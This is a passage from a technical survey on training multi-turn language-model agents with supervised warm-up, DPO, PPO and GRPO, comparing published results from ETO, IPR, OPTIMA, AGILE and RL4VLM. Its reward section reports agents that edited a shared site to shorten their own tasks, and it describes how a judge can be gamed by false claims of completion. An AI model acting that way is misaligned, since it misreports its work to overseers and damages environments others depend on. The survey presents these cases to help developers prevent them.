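| Llama 3.1 8B, WebShop | 47%, 840 | 48%, 776 | 50%, 633 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, BabyAI | 77%, 836 | 87%, 342 | 88%, 327 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, WebShop | 44%, 1,014 | 54%, 886 | 56%, 726 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, BabyAI | 47%, 2,062 | 58%, 1,199 | 75%, 893 |

The bonus may matter less than the choice of examples. It does not depend on the model's parameters, so it affects training only by shifting the point on the sigmoid curve where the loss is evaluated. For a six-step trajectory with 80 tokens per step, at the settings used for Llama, the printed formula makes the first update about 0.3% smaller. Plain KTO had already achieved most of the token savings on BabyAI. The large difference in Qwen's success rate there is hard to explain from the formula and could partly reflect variation between runs.

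Success and average reward can also move in opposite directions. DEPO slightly raised Llama's success rate on WebShop, but average reward fell from 0.79 to 0.72. The labels treated a purchase worth 0.8 as bad, so the agent may have become less likely to make purchases that earn partial credit and more likely to earn nothing.

### DPO in recent agents

Developers still use DPO, often as a short stage after a large supervised one. Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen3-Coder-30B on 30,395 verified trajectories, then applied DPO to 1,150 pairs from their branching method. The table gives scores on τ²-Bench, on the multi-turn part of BFCL v4 (a test of function calling) and on MCP-Atlas (a test with many different tool servers).

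| Stage | τ²-Bench | BFCL v4, multi-turn | MCP-Atlas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 52.4 | 30.4 | 16.9 |
| Supervised | 85.1 | 60.6 | 52.8 |
| Supervised, then DPO | 88.2 | 62.8 | 56.2 |

DPO supplied less than a tenth of the total improvement on each benchmark, though it used very few preference pairs. On BFCL, the score for requests with missing parameters rose by 8.0 points, but the score for requests with missing functions fell by 1.5. The MCP-Atlas gain amounts to three of the 89 tasks, so it could be due to chance, but all three averages rose.

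Other developers place DPO between the warm-up and reinforcement learning. *MiroThinker* (2025) trained its research agent with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then GRPO. The developers collected pairs from the supervised model and ranked them only by whether the final answer was correct, because they had found that rules favouring a particular number of steps or style of plan introduced biases. The losing trajectories also had to reach a proper final answer, without repetition or truncation, which keeps out the kind of noise that hurt Shi and colleagues' agents.

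The DPO stage in *MiroThinker* also includes a supervised loss on the winning trajectories to keep training stable. Although the stages run in sequence, the recipe is therefore strictly a warm-up followed by joint training on both losses. After GRPO, the 30-billion-parameter agent scored 8 to 10 points higher on average than its supervised version and took many more actions per task. That comparison includes the effects of both DPO and GRPO, so it does not show how much DPO contributed. *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* keeps the same order and adds an earlier stage that trains planning and reasoning on single turns. For its smaller model, it also adds guidance from a stronger model to the DPO stage and reports better results than with standard DPO.

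Speed is the main reason to keep DPO in these recipes. On τ-bench with the 9B model, each of Chen and Yuille's training steps took 1.6 times as long as a supervised step, while GRPO's took 13.6 times as long because it had to generate new multi-turn rollouts. However, their preference pairs cover only histories from the expert trajectories, so the agent has no preferences to learn from when its own actions lead it somewhere the expert never went. Chen and Yuille expect online training to do better on tasks that require such exploration.

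## Following the warm-up with PPO or GRPO

PPO and GRPO collect fresh attempts from the current agent before every update, so the agent also trains on situations that no expert trajectory covers. However, the developer has to run environments throughout training, and the training is harder to keep stable. All the experiments below involve agents that take several actions, although some of the tasks are small card games.

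### One training step

A training step has five parts:

1. The developer draws a batch of tasks, resets an environment for each rollout, and lets the current agent act until it finishes or reaches a turn limit. The program stores every token, the probability the agent gave it, and the mask that separates the agent's tokens from the observations.
2. The environment, or a judge, scores each trajectory and sometimes individual actions.
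3. The algorithm turns these scores into an advantage for each turn or token.
4. The clipped objective updates the agent, often with several passes over the same rollouts. PPO also updates its value model.
5. The developer discards the rollouts and samples new ones from the updated agent.

PPO and GRPO differ in the third part because only PPO has a value model. The value model matters more over several turns than in a single answer because it can show where an attempt went wrong.

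PPO usually computes advantages with generalised advantage estimation. Let $V(h_t)$ be the value model's prediction of the final reward before turn $t$, and let $r_t$ be the reward for that turn, which is zero until the end if the task has only an outcome reward. Then

$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(h_{t+1})-V(h_t),\qquad A_t=\sum_{l=0}^{n-t}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}$$

where $V$ is zero once the episode has ended. The term $\delta_t$ is the change in the prediction caused by one turn. The setting $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, determines how much later changes count towards earlier actions. The table applies this to the WebShop purchase that scored 0.5 because the agent skipped the colour option, with invented predictions and $\gamma=1$.

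| Action | $V(h_t)$ | $\delta_t$ | $A_t$ at $\lambda=0.5$ | $A_t$ at $\lambda=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 0.6 | +0.1 | +0.075 | −0.1 |
| Open the product | 0.7 | +0.1 | −0.05 | −0.2 |
| Buy without choosing the option | 0.8 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 |

At $\lambda=0.5$, the last action gets nearly all the blame, even though WebShop gives no step rewards. This depends on the value model correctly valuing the product page at 0.8. If its predictions are wrong, the wrong turn gets the blame. Setting $\lambda=1$ reduces the reliance on these predictions but spreads the blame over the whole attempt.

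GRPO has no value predictions, so it gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. Suppose three other attempts at this task choose the option and score 1.0. The failed attempt gets −1.73 on all its tokens, including its sensible search, and the other three get +0.58 each. If all four wrote the same search, those weights add up to zero, and the search contributes nothing to the first gradient step (provided the loss does not divide by length). Comparing attempts therefore partly replaces the value model, but less so when the attempts diverge early or word the same idea differently.

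In PPO, a new value model starts with arbitrary predictions, and updates based on them can damage a good warmed-up agent. Training the value model on a few batches before changing the agent can reduce this risk. GRPO avoids this problem but needs several attempts from the same starting state, which are easy to run in a simulator and harder on a live website.

With a discount factor of 0.99 per token, an action gets credit for only 5% of a reward that arrives 300 tokens later, and a single turn of reasoning may be that long. Discounting once per turn instead avoids penalising actions for the length of the text that follows them.

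### Clipping and the reference model

Clipping removes a token's gradient only when its probability has already moved past the limit in the direction its advantage favours. Suppose an update raises a token's probability from 0.30 to 0.39, a ratio of 1.3, which exceeds the usual limit of 1.2. If the token's advantage is positive, its gradient is zero. If the advantage is negative, the probability has moved the wrong way, and the gradient still lowers it.

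The probability ratio that PPO and GRPO clip can cover one token or a whole action. *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent* uses the whole action in its GRPO objective. If every token in a 100-token action becomes 1% more likely, each token's ratio is only 1.01, but the action's ratio is about 2.7. The same clipping limit is therefore much stricter for long actions when the ratio covers the whole action.

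A KL penalty can also keep the agent close to the warmed-up model. *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent* omits it because, in early experiments, it slowed training without improving performance. Clipping only limits each update relative to the policy that produced the latest rollouts, so without a KL penalty the agent can still drift far from the warmed-up model over many updates.

### Learning when to ask an expert

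*AGILE* (Feng, He and colleagues, 2024) trained an agent that can consult an expert in exchange for a lower reward. Its ProductQA dataset has 88,229 questions and answers about Amazon products. For each question, the agent looks up notes in its memory, can search a product table, and then either answers or asks the expert for advice. It can also save what it learns for later questions.

A correct answer receives a reward of 1 and a wrong answer receives 0. Asking the simulated expert subtracts $c$, usually 0.3, from the reward. The expert returns the reference answer, so asking gives a reward of 0.7 when $c$ is 0.3. If only the present question mattered, the agent should then ask whenever its chance of being right is below 70%. Demonstrations cannot easily teach this rule, because that chance depends on what the model being trained knows. In the ProductQA warm-up data, GPT-4 decided whether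 the context was enough to answer, so the agent learned GPT-4's judgement.

Advice also helps with later questions, which creates a problem of scale. A full trajectory covers a long series of questions and can run to millions of tokens. Feng and colleagues therefore treat each question as a separate episode and add the estimated future value of anything saved in memory:

$$\tilde r_i=r_i+V(S_{i+1})-V(S_i)$$

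Here $S_i$ is the agent's state, including its memory, before question $i$. When the agent asks, they replace the difference in value with a bonus of $0.1/(M+1)$ if a similar question comes later, where $M$ is the number of similar questions already in memory. The first request on a topic is then worth 0.8 instead of 0.7, and a request with four similar questions in memory is worth 0.72.

The ProductQA agent started from Vicuna-13B, a 2023 chat model. Behaviour cloning ran for two epochs on 55,772 single-question trajectories, followed by one epoch of PPO at a tenth of the learning rate. The agent for MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance exam questions, started from a 7-billion-parameter medical model. The table shows the results before and after PPO. The score is accuracy minus a penalty for advice.

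| Experiment | Cost $c$ | Advice rate | Accuracy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProductQA | 0.3 | 25.6% → 23.3% | 84.3% → 85.4% | 0.766 → 0.784 |
| MedMCQA | 0.4 | 32.2% → 31.6% | 83.7% → 85.2% | 0.708 → 0.726 |
| HotpotQA | 0.3 | 17.1% → 15.6% | 66.8% → 67.5% | 0.617 → 0.628 |
| ProductQA, random advice in warm-up | 0.3 | 1.4% → 30.6% | 74.9% → 89.0% | 0.745 → 0.798 |
| ProductQA, random advice in warm-up | 0.1 | 1.4% → 67.1% | 74.9% → 98.1% | 0.748 → 0.914 |

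PPO's gain in the standard setup was small but repeatable, with three runs on ProductQA scoring 0.784, 0.787 and 0.788. Most of the improvement came from imitation. Vicuna scored 0.122 with prompting alone, while the cloned agent, before PPO, beat GPT-4's 0.718 in the same framework. Removing product search lowered the final agent's score to 0.717, a much bigger loss than skipping PPO.

The PPO agent learned something about when to ask. In one comparison, its accuracy was 85.4%, against 81.2% for an agent that used up the same number of requests on the first questions it received.

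In the more surprising random-advice experiments, Feng and colleagues rebuilt the demonstrations so that they included requests for advice at random in 25% of cases. The agent cloned from them rarely asked for advice and scored worse than the standard cloned agent, but it reached a higher final score after PPO. They suggest that the random requests let it explore in every direction. An action with a probability of 25% is seldom the agent's first choice, but it still appears often in sampled rollouts, so PPO can learn when it increases the reward. This result comes from one run, but it fits the earlier evidence that the best supervised checkpoint can be a poor starting point.

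When the penalty for asking fell, PPO adapted the agent without new demonstrations. Reinforcement learning seems to help most when the demonstrations contain the right actions but in the wrong proportions.

### A vision-language agent

RL4VLM applies the same sequence to an agent that sees images. In *Fine-Tuning Large Vision-Language Models as Decision-Making Agents via Reinforcement Learning*, Zhai, Bai and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA model on four games and a version of ALFWorld with pictures. The games are NumberLine, in which the agent moves a number towards a target; EZPoints and Points24, in which it builds a formula from playing cards that equals 12 or 24; and Blackjack.

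For each game, a program that could play it generated 20,000 to 50,000 demonstration steps. For ALFWorld, the developers collected about 45,000 steps from 1,000 attempts by GPT-4V, which completed 19.4% of the tasks. They don't mention removing the failed attempts, so this warm-up probably taught the output format and plausible actions more than how to finish the task. After one epoch of supervised training per task, they ran PPO with a small value network that took the agent's hidden states as input.

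The agent writes its reasoning before each action, and the reasoning dominates the probability of the output. In ALFWorld, the average log-probability was −20.3 for the reasoning and −0.4 for the action. Zhai and colleagues therefore scale down the reasoning with a factor $w$ (which they call $\lambda$):

$$\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)\;\leftarrow\;w\log\pi_\theta(\text{reasoning}\mid h_t)+\log\pi_\theta(\text{command}\mid h_t,\text{reasoning})$$

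If an update raises the log-probability of the reasoning by 1 and leaves that of the command unchanged, the PPO ratio is 2.7 without the factor $w$ and 1.22 with $w=0.2$, the value used for ALFWorld. On NumberLine, training worked with $w$ between 0.3 and 0.5 but failed at 0.1 or below and at 0.7 or above.

The table gives success rates in per cent. The last column is for a small network that chooses actions directly, with no warm-up and no written reasoning.

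| Task | Cloned | Cloned, then PPO | The same, without reasoning | Small network, PPO only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NumberLine | 24.8 | 89.4 | 26.9 | 87.1 |
| EZPoints | 23.0 | 50.0 | 29.9 | 0 |
| Points24 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Blackjack | 23.1 | 40.2 | 40.4 | 38.8 |
| ALFWorld with images | 17.7 | 21.7 | 16.3 | 0 |

PPO clearly improved performance on three of the games. The small network did almost as well on NumberLine and Blackjack, so those games provide little evidence about the value of a warm-up. EZPoints provides better evidence because only the language model agents succeeded at it, but the small network also differs in size and pre-training, so the comparison does not isolate the warm-up. Reasoning helped greatly on NumberLine and EZPoints and made no difference in Blackjack.

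The ALFWorld gain is much less certain. The PPO scores are the highest points on training curves, and with 200 episodes for each of four seeds, sampling error alone is about 1.5 points. PPO improved performance on four of the six types of household task but reduced it on the other two. Training was also very short, since each update used 1,024 steps and the 5,000-step limit allowed only about five rounds of rollouts. Zhai and colleagues attribute the small gain to the variety of tasks and the large number of possible actions.

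### The claim that PPO is unstable

The evidence usually cited against PPO for agents is its poor result as a baseline for ETO. On 140 familiar ALFWorld tasks, the cloned agent's success rate fell from 60.0% to 22.1% after PPO. Song and colleagues say ALFWorld's all-or-nothing reward made PPO's instability worse.

The sparse reward cannot be the whole explanation. An agent that succeeds 60% of the time produces plenty of successes and failures to learn from, and if it had still learned nothing, it should have stayed near 60%. The loss of 53 tasks means that the PPO updates made the agent worse. An inaccurate value model, a high learning rate or too weak a KL penalty could each have caused this. Song and colleagues give the learning rates, batch sizes and epochs for cloning and for ETO but none for PPO, so it is unclear which of these was at fault or how hard they tried to tune PPO.

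IPR almost certainly reprints the PPO scores from the ETO paper, so the ALFWorld collapse should count as one result, not two. Xiong and colleagues list PPO at 64.2 on WebShop and at 22.1 and 29.1 on the two ALFWorld sets, exactly as in the ETO paper. Their scores for ETO and rejection fine-tuning also match to the decimal on all three tests, although they report fewer training tasks and a different WebShop score for the cloned agent. Independent training runs would be very unlikely to agree on all nine scores. The two papers also share authors, and IPR reuses ETO's expert trajectories.

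IPR does add evidence on ordinary PPO in InterCodeSQL, where the agent queries a database over several turns, and on Step-PPO, which rewards each action with the average result of five continuations by the cloned agent. The table gives average rewards out of 100.

| Method | WebShop | InterCodeSQL | ALFWorld, seen | ALFWorld, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 60.2 | 54.9 | 60.0 | 67.2 |
| PPO, outcome reward | 64.2 | 52.4 | 22.1 | 29.1 |
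| Step-PPO | 64.0 | 60.2 | 65.7 | 69.4 |
| ETO | 67.4 | 57.2 | 68.6 | 72.4 |

Xiong and colleagues still describe Step-PPO as unstable on WebShop and ALFWorld, though in their results it beat cloning on every test and beat ETO on InterCodeSQL. The improvement on unseen ALFWorld tasks amounts to only three of 134, but performance did not collapse. The step rewards may have prevented a collapse, since they indicate which actions were promising. But if the outcome-reward figures do come from the earlier paper, the two PPO runs may also have had different settings.

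More recent PPO results on WebShop are much better than those in the ETO paper. Wang and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter agent made fully correct purchases in 61.9% of episodes after PPO. The ETO paper's PPO agent did so in 33.5%, only 0.5 percentage points more than the behaviour-cloned agent it started from.

Several things changed between 2024 and 2026, and no experiment separates their effects. The base models improved, and Wang and colleagues warmed up their model mainly on its own successes. Researchers also adapted PPO to multi-turn tasks. For example, *SAPO* (2026) cites Turn-PPO, in which Junbo Li and colleagues estimate one advantage per turn. A fair conclusion is that PPO can ruin a cloned agent in particular runs, but that these failures are not a reason to rule it out. Training can still be unstable, as when FactAgent occasionally collapsed without a warm-up.

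### What the reward measures

Reinforcement learning improves whatever the reward measures, so errors in the reward can matter more than the choice between PPO and GRPO. A program that checks the final state is usually the safest source of reward, but its all-or-nothing result gives little information about a long attempt.

Step rewards fill this gap, but they can also encourage needless actions. Suppose each action earns the estimated chance of eventual success. On a page where that chance is 80%, every harmless extra click would earn another 0.8, so an algorithm that adds up these rewards could teach the agent to keep clicking. Rewarding the *change* in the estimate avoids this. A click that leaves the chance at 80% earns nothing, and over the whole attempt the changes add up to the final estimate minus the first. Feng and colleagues use this form for the value of saved notes.

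Many tasks have no program that can check success, so WebRL, which Zehan Qi and colleagues published in 2024 for web agents, trains a reward model to judge whether the agent completed its instruction. A learned model can also estimate step rewards with less computation than running continuations from each step. Xiong and colleagues trained one on 70,000 actions from two Llama 2 agents and used it to choose preference pairs on WebShop. It raised the average reward of a Llama 3 agent, whose actions were not in that data, from 66.2 to 70.6, while running the continuations gave 72.0. Those agents were trained with DPO and a supervised loss. PPO would be a harder test of such a model, because the agent keeps changing in response to the model's scores.

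Developers can also prompt a general language model to judge the agent's attempts. Feng and colleagues found that GPT-4's judgments matched a human's on 94 of 100 long answers. They sensibly used it only for evaluation and based the reward on exact matches with short answers. A judge that mislabels 6% of successes and 6% of failures would be right about 94% of the attempts it approves if the agent succeeds half the time, but only 45% if the agent succeeds 5% of the time. A warm-up that raises the agent's success rate therefore makes the judge's approvals more reliable.

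Random errors of this kind mainly slow learning. The judge still gives successes an average reward of 0.94 and failures 0.06, so training favours success. Consistent errors are more dangerous. If the judge always approves answers that confidently claim the task is complete, the agent can get more reward by making that claim than by doing the task, and more rollouts will only make it learn this behaviour faster.

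Even a correct check of the final result can reward the wrong behaviour. Agents training on WorkArena, a set of enterprise software tasks, reportedly edited the site's homepage to shorten their own task, which broke the task for later agents. An outcome reward that checks only task completion does not penalise this, because the damage occurs outside the attempt being scored.

Such edits also undermine GRPO, which assumes that all attempts in a group start from the same state. If one attempt changes the site, the others may fail for reasons unrelated to their own actions, and the update still makes those actions less likely. The most reliable remedy is to give each attempt its own copy of the site, restored from a clean state. Developers can also remove permissions that the task does not need and check the final state for unrequested changes.

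### Signs of trouble

Reward alone does not reliably show whether a run is going well. The table lists four other signs a developer can monitor from the first updates.

| Sign | Common causes | Remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Most groups have no difference in reward | Tasks too hard or too easy | Change the task mix, add partial credit, or warm up for longer if nearly all attempts fail |
| Attempts at one task become almost identical | Updates too large, or a narrow warm-up | Lower the learning rate, add a KL penalty, or start from an earlier checkpoint |
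| More actions fail to parse | The agent has drifted from the warm-up's format | Penalise invalid output, or return to an earlier checkpoint with smaller updates |
| Training reward rises but held-out success does not | Overfitting, reward gaming, or credit for minor goals | Read the trajectories, add new tasks, or correct the reward |

When every rollout in a group gets the same reward, the group wastes memory as well as rollouts. *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent* drops such groups' tokens from the batch and replaces them with tokens from groups whose rewards differ, which keeps the effective batch size constant.

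Tiny reward differences within a group can be worse than none. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so rewards of 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.91 produce the same advantages as 0, 0, 0 and 1. If a model judge supplied those scores, the update may be amplifying noise. Removing the division or ignoring groups with a very small spread prevents this.

The way a training setup handles malformed actions can hide format decay. When the output contains no readable action, Zhai and colleagues choose a legal action at random. This keeps the episode going and adds exploration, but the agent may be rewarded for a random action it did not choose, and the update then makes the malformed text more likely. Developers who do this should count malformed outputs separately, since the success rate may hold steady for a while as the format decays.

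Their Points24 results show that reward can improve without an improvement in success rate. The agent loses a point for every illegal move and gains ten for a correct formula. After PPO, its average return rose from −13.52 to −11.84, but its success rate fell from 2.6% to 2.3%. It had probably learned to make fewer illegal moves without getting better at finding the formula.

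## Alternating or combining supervised training with DPO

Supervised training can also continue after DPO has begun. OPTIMA alternates rounds of supervised training with rounds of DPO, while IPR adds a supervised term to the DPO loss. Both methods train multi-turn agents, but some of the evidence about the combined loss comes from mathematics and chat, where the model writes a single answer.

### OPTIMA step by step

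*OPTIMA* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) trains pairs of agents that solve a task by talking to each other. One Llama 3 8B model plays both agents without any tools, so each agent's observations are its partner's messages. In the information-exchange tasks, each agent holds some of the documents needed to answer a question. In the debate tasks, one agent proposes a solution and the other criticises it.

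No expert demonstrates these conversations. The supervised data are the model's own best attempts, so the supervised rounds are rejection fine-tuning, not behaviour cloning. The reward that ranks the attempts is

$$R(e)=R_{\text{task}}(e)-\lambda_{\text{token}}\,\frac{\text{tokens in }e}{\text{tokens in the longest attempt}}+\frac{\lambda_{\text{loss}}}{R_{\text{loss}}(e)}$$

$R_{\text{task}}$ is accuracy, or the overlap with the correct answer (F1). $R_{\text{loss}}$ is the loss that the untrained model assigns to the least natural message in the conversation, so the last term rewards readable language. $\lambda_{\text{token}}$ ranges from 0.4 to 0.6, and $\lambda_{\text{loss}}$ from 0.6 to 1. The table shows scores for three invented attempts at one question, with $\lambda_{\text{token}} = 0.6$ and $\lambda_{\text{loss}} = 1$.

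| Attempt | Task score | Tokens | $R_{\text{loss}}$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 1 | 200 | 2 | 1 − 0.3 + 0.5 = 1.2 |
| Correct and long | 1 | 400 | 2 | 1 − 0.6 + 0.5 = 0.9 |
| Wrong, very short, fluent | 0 | 100 | 1 | 0 − 0.15 + 1 = 0.85 |

Training then has four steps:

1. The untrained model attempts each task several times, with a random instruction to write in a format such as JSON or a list. Without this instruction, its conversations are too alike even at a high temperature. The developers keep the best attempt at each task if it passes a threshold, then the top 70% of those. They delete the format instructions and fine-tune the model on the conversations. (They skip the format instructions for the two mathematics datasets.)
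2. The new model attempts the tasks again. The developers select conversations in the same way, with a reward threshold of 0.5 or 0.6, and run a round of supervised training.
3. The resulting model generates preference pairs with a search tree and trains on them with DPO.
4. The process returns to step 2, for six rounds in total.

The threshold in step 2 applies to the total reward, so the wrong answer in the table could pass it. That would happen only if no attempt at the question scored higher, so most of the supervised data are probably successful attempts.

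### Preference pairs from a search tree

The root of the tree is the task, every other node is a message, and each path from the root to a leaf is a complete conversation. To expand the tree, OPTIMA excludes messages at or next to the end of a conversation and messages that closely resemble ones it has already expanded. From the rest, it takes the ten with the highest rewards and picks one at random, favouring higher rewards. The agents continue the conversation from that message to the end three times, so eight expansions produce 24 conversations. Each finished conversation receives a reward, and each earlier message receives the average reward of the messages that follow it.

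In OPTIMA, two messages can form a pair if they continue the same conversation history, the better one has an estimated reward above 0.4 (0.45 for one dataset), and their estimates differ by more than 0.2. Suppose three messages that continue the same history have estimates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. The first two are too close to form a pair, but each can form one with the third. OPTIMA keeps the half of the pairs whose better messages have the highest estimated rewards.

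These pairs isolate a single message, unlike ETO's pairs of whole trajectories. The estimates are still noisy, since a message late in the tree may have only one or a few continuations. The whole procedure took under 12 hours on eight A100 GPUs for most tasks and about 24 hours for MATH.

### SFT only, DPO only and alternating

Chen, Yuan and colleagues also ran all the rounds with supervised training only and with DPO only. The table gives accuracy or F1, with the average number of tokens per conversation in brackets.

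| Task | SFT only | DPO only | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 54.5 (68) | 52.5 (46) | **55.6** (63) |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 72.4 (61) | 66.1 (36) | **74.2** (55) |
| TriviaQA | 71.9 (52) | 69.3 (69) | **77.1** (33) |
| CBT | **71.8** (39) | 66.7 (37) | 70.1 (39) |
| MATH | 30.1 (830) | **30.4** (273) | 29.3 (488) |
| GSM8K | 79.5 (312) | 78.5 (270) | **80.4** (247) |
| ARC-Challenge | 74.1 (92) | 74.5 (98) | **77.1** (88) |
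| MMLU | 56.8 (124) | 59.6 (62) | **60.2** (57) |

Alternating came first on six of the eight tasks, second on CBT and last on MATH. Some of its leads are small, and a score of 80% on GSM8K's 1,319 test questions has a standard error of about 1.1 points.

The advantage is also much weaker in the paper's other experiments. With Llama 3.2 3B, alternating came first on only one of five tasks. It led on one of three tests on datasets the agents had not trained on, and on neither of the two tasks with three agents. The result depends on the reward too. Without the token penalty, alternating scored 63.5 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, while SFT alone scored 72.4 and DPO alone scored 72.9.

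The runs labelled DPO-only include a supervised term in the loss, whereas the alternating runs use plain DPO. The experiment therefore compares supervised, joint and alternating training, with no run on plain DPO alone.

In the debate tasks, every supervised round restarts from the original Llama 3 to avoid overfitting to a small dataset. This discards the weights from the previous DPO round, which affects later rounds only through the conversations it helped generate. A debate model that finishes with a DPO round has therefore been trained sequentially, with one supervised stage followed by one DPO stage. Only the information-exchange models alternate on the same weights. Alternating did best on three of the four tasks in each group, so most of the benefit may come from regenerating the data.

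When the weights do carry over, a supervised round can undo some of what DPO achieved. Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) used DPO in *DeLoop* to stop agents from repeating a tool call that returns the same result as before. In each pair, the rejected response is the repeated call, and the preferred response is the first different, non-repeating call the agent made later in the same attempt. After DPO, Qwen3-8B repeated itself in 6.5% of tasks on CodeGym, a set of multi-turn tool-use problems. Supervised training on solved tasks then raised this to 29.7%, and a second DPO stage cut it to 2.3%. Over the same three stages, the success rate went from 16.4% to 12.5% to 21.1%. This was a small screening experiment, but it suggests finishing an alternating run with DPO.

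### How IPR estimates step rewards

IPR (iterative step-level process refinement) starts with ordinary behaviour cloning on expert trajectories. To find the agent's mistakes, Xiong and colleagues then put it in the state the expert had reached at each turn of a trajectory and let it choose its own action and finish the task.

They next estimate how good the expert's action and the agent's action were. From the state after each action, a frozen copy of the cloned agent finishes the task $N=5$ times at a temperature of 1. The step reward is the average final reward:

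$$r_{\text{step}}(h_t,a_t)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}r\big(u,e^{(i)}\big)$$

If the action ends the episode, the step reward is the outcome reward. The table shows an invented WebShop example in which the agent and the expert open different products.

| Action | Final rewards of the five continuations | Step reward |
|---|---|---|
| Expert opens a product with the right option | 1.0, 0.5, 1.0, 0.5, 1.0 | 0.8 |
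| Agent opens a product without it | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.4 |

Xiong and colleagues create a preference pair if the expert's step reward exceeds the agent's by more than a threshold and the agent's attempt also ends with a lower reward than the expert's. The threshold is 0.01 on WebShop, 0.1 on InterCodeSQL and 0.5 on ALFWorld. A gap of 0.4 exceeds the threshold on WebShop but not on ALFWorld.

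Estimates from five continuations per action are noisy. Suppose the reward is all-or-nothing and the cloned agent would succeed 60% of the time after either action. The expert's action would still appear better by more than 0.5 about 5% of the time, and by more than 0.01 about 37% of the time. The condition on the final reward removes some of these false pairs. On WebShop, up to 82% of the pairs agreed with a hand-written scoring rule for each page. That test used a threshold of 0.35, so the training pairs, which used a threshold of 0.01, were probably less accurate.

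The step reward determines which turns produce a preference pair. The winner in each pair is everything the expert did from that turn onwards, and the loser is everything the agent did. Training therefore also penalises sensible actions the agent took after its mistake.

IPR's loss adds three terms with equal weight:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPR}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{trajectory DPO}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{step DPO}}-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi_\theta(e_w\mid u)\big]$$

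The first loss compares whole trajectories, as ETO does. The second compares the remainders described above, and the third is a supervised loss on the winning trajectory. The updated agent then explores the expert trajectories again to produce new pairs.

### Results and the effect of each term

The table gives average rewards out of 100 for Llama-2-7B. The last three rows each remove one term from the loss.

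| Training | WebShop | InterCodeSQL | ALFWorld, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up only | 60.2 | 54.9 | 67.2 |
| ETO | 67.4 | 57.2 | 72.4 |
| IPR, first round | 63.6 | 56.6 | 68.7 |
| IPR, best round | 71.3 | 61.3 | 74.7 |
| IPR without trajectory DPO | 70.2 | 59.3 | 72.4 |
| IPR without step DPO | 66.4 | 58.0 | 70.2 |
| IPR without the supervised term | 61.8 | 31.7 | 64.9 |

IPR beat ETO on all three tests, scoring 70.3 to ETO's 68.6 on seen ALFWorld tasks. It needed several rounds to do so, because its first-round scores were below ETO's best on every test. Xiong and colleagues report each method's best round, which makes both sets of scores slightly optimistic. IPR peaked in the third or fourth round and was worse by the fifth, probably because it had overfitted to the training tasks.

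Removing the supervised term lowered reward the most. On InterCodeSQL, reward fell to 31.7, below the 54.9 the agent had earned after the warm-up. Removing step-level DPO lowered reward by 3 to 5 points, and removing trajectory-level DPO lowered it by 1 to 2.

IPR's lead over ETO may not be robust. Gao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Solving the Granularity Mismatch*, reran both methods on two Qwen2.5 models with three random seeds. Over the same environments, IPR averaged 55.5 and ETO 55.4 with the 1.5B model, and 63.8 and 63.5 with the 7B model. They describe collecting data only once. If their IPR runs also had a single round, that would help explain the near tie.

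Gao and colleagues also propose an extension, HPL (hierarchical preference learning), which keeps IPR's three terms and adds DPO on groups of actions, such as going to the fridge, opening it and taking an apple. GPT-4o divides the expert trajectory into these groups, and the cloned agent writes an alternative of the same length for each one. Training starts with short groups and clear differences in reward. With the 7B model, HPL averaged 67.3, compared with 65.2 when it cut each trajectory into three equal parts instead. They argue that step-level estimates are noisy because they spread a small number of continuations over too many decisions. Grouping actions leaves fewer decisions to estimate.

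### Why DPO needs a supervised term

DPO can lower its loss while making both trajectories less likely, as the harmful update in the earlier WebShop example showed. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) introduces the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the winning trajectory's probability.

This fall is to be expected after a warm-up. The argument in *From r to Q* (2024) can be put as an identity that holds for any policy:

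$$\mathbb{E}_{e\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(e\mid u)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(e\mid u)}\right]=-\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big]\le 0$$

On average, any change to the model lowers the log-probability of trajectories typical of the reference model. If the warm-up used the same expert trajectories that later serve as winners, the winners are typical of the reference model, so DPO should make them less likely.

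DPO also does little to reverse the fall in the winner's probability. Once the loser has become very unlikely, the margin $m$ is large and the weight on the winner, $\beta(1-\sigma(m))$, is close to zero, even if the winner has become less likely too. A supervised term continues to raise the winner's probability. *3D-Properties* (2024) derives this advantage from the gradients.

In chat models, *Unintentional Unalignment* traces the displacement to pairs whose two responses have similar internal representations, and removing those pairs largely prevented the harm. Step-level pairs for agents may often be similar in this way, because both responses continue the same history and may differ in only one argument of a tool call.

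Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, tested the supervised term directly on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that the model answers in a single turn. Their loss, which OPTIMA's DPO-only runs also use, is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}-\frac{\alpha}{L_w}\log\pi_\theta(e_w\mid u)$$

where $L_w$ is the number of tokens in the winner and $\alpha=1$. The table shows the accuracy of Llama-2-70B-Chat after one round on the same preference pairs.

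| Starting point | DPO | DPO with the supervised term |
|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 61.8% | 73.1% |
| After supervised training on the winners | 60.3% | 73.1% |

A warm-up was not a substitute for adding the supervised term to DPO. Under plain DPO, the log-probability of the winning answers fell during training, and it fell more after a warm-up. With the supervised term added, it rose. Supervised training alone made the wrong answers more likely along with the right ones, and accuracy reached only 65.2%.

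### When the supervised term does harm

The supervised term helps only if the winner is worth imitating. In the DeLoop experiments, adding it to DPO raised the share of tasks with repeated calls from 6.1% to 27.0% and lowered the success rate from 25.9% to 21.3%. Chen, Singh and colleagues recorded the average log-probabilities before and after training:

| Loss | Winner | Loser |
|---|---|---|
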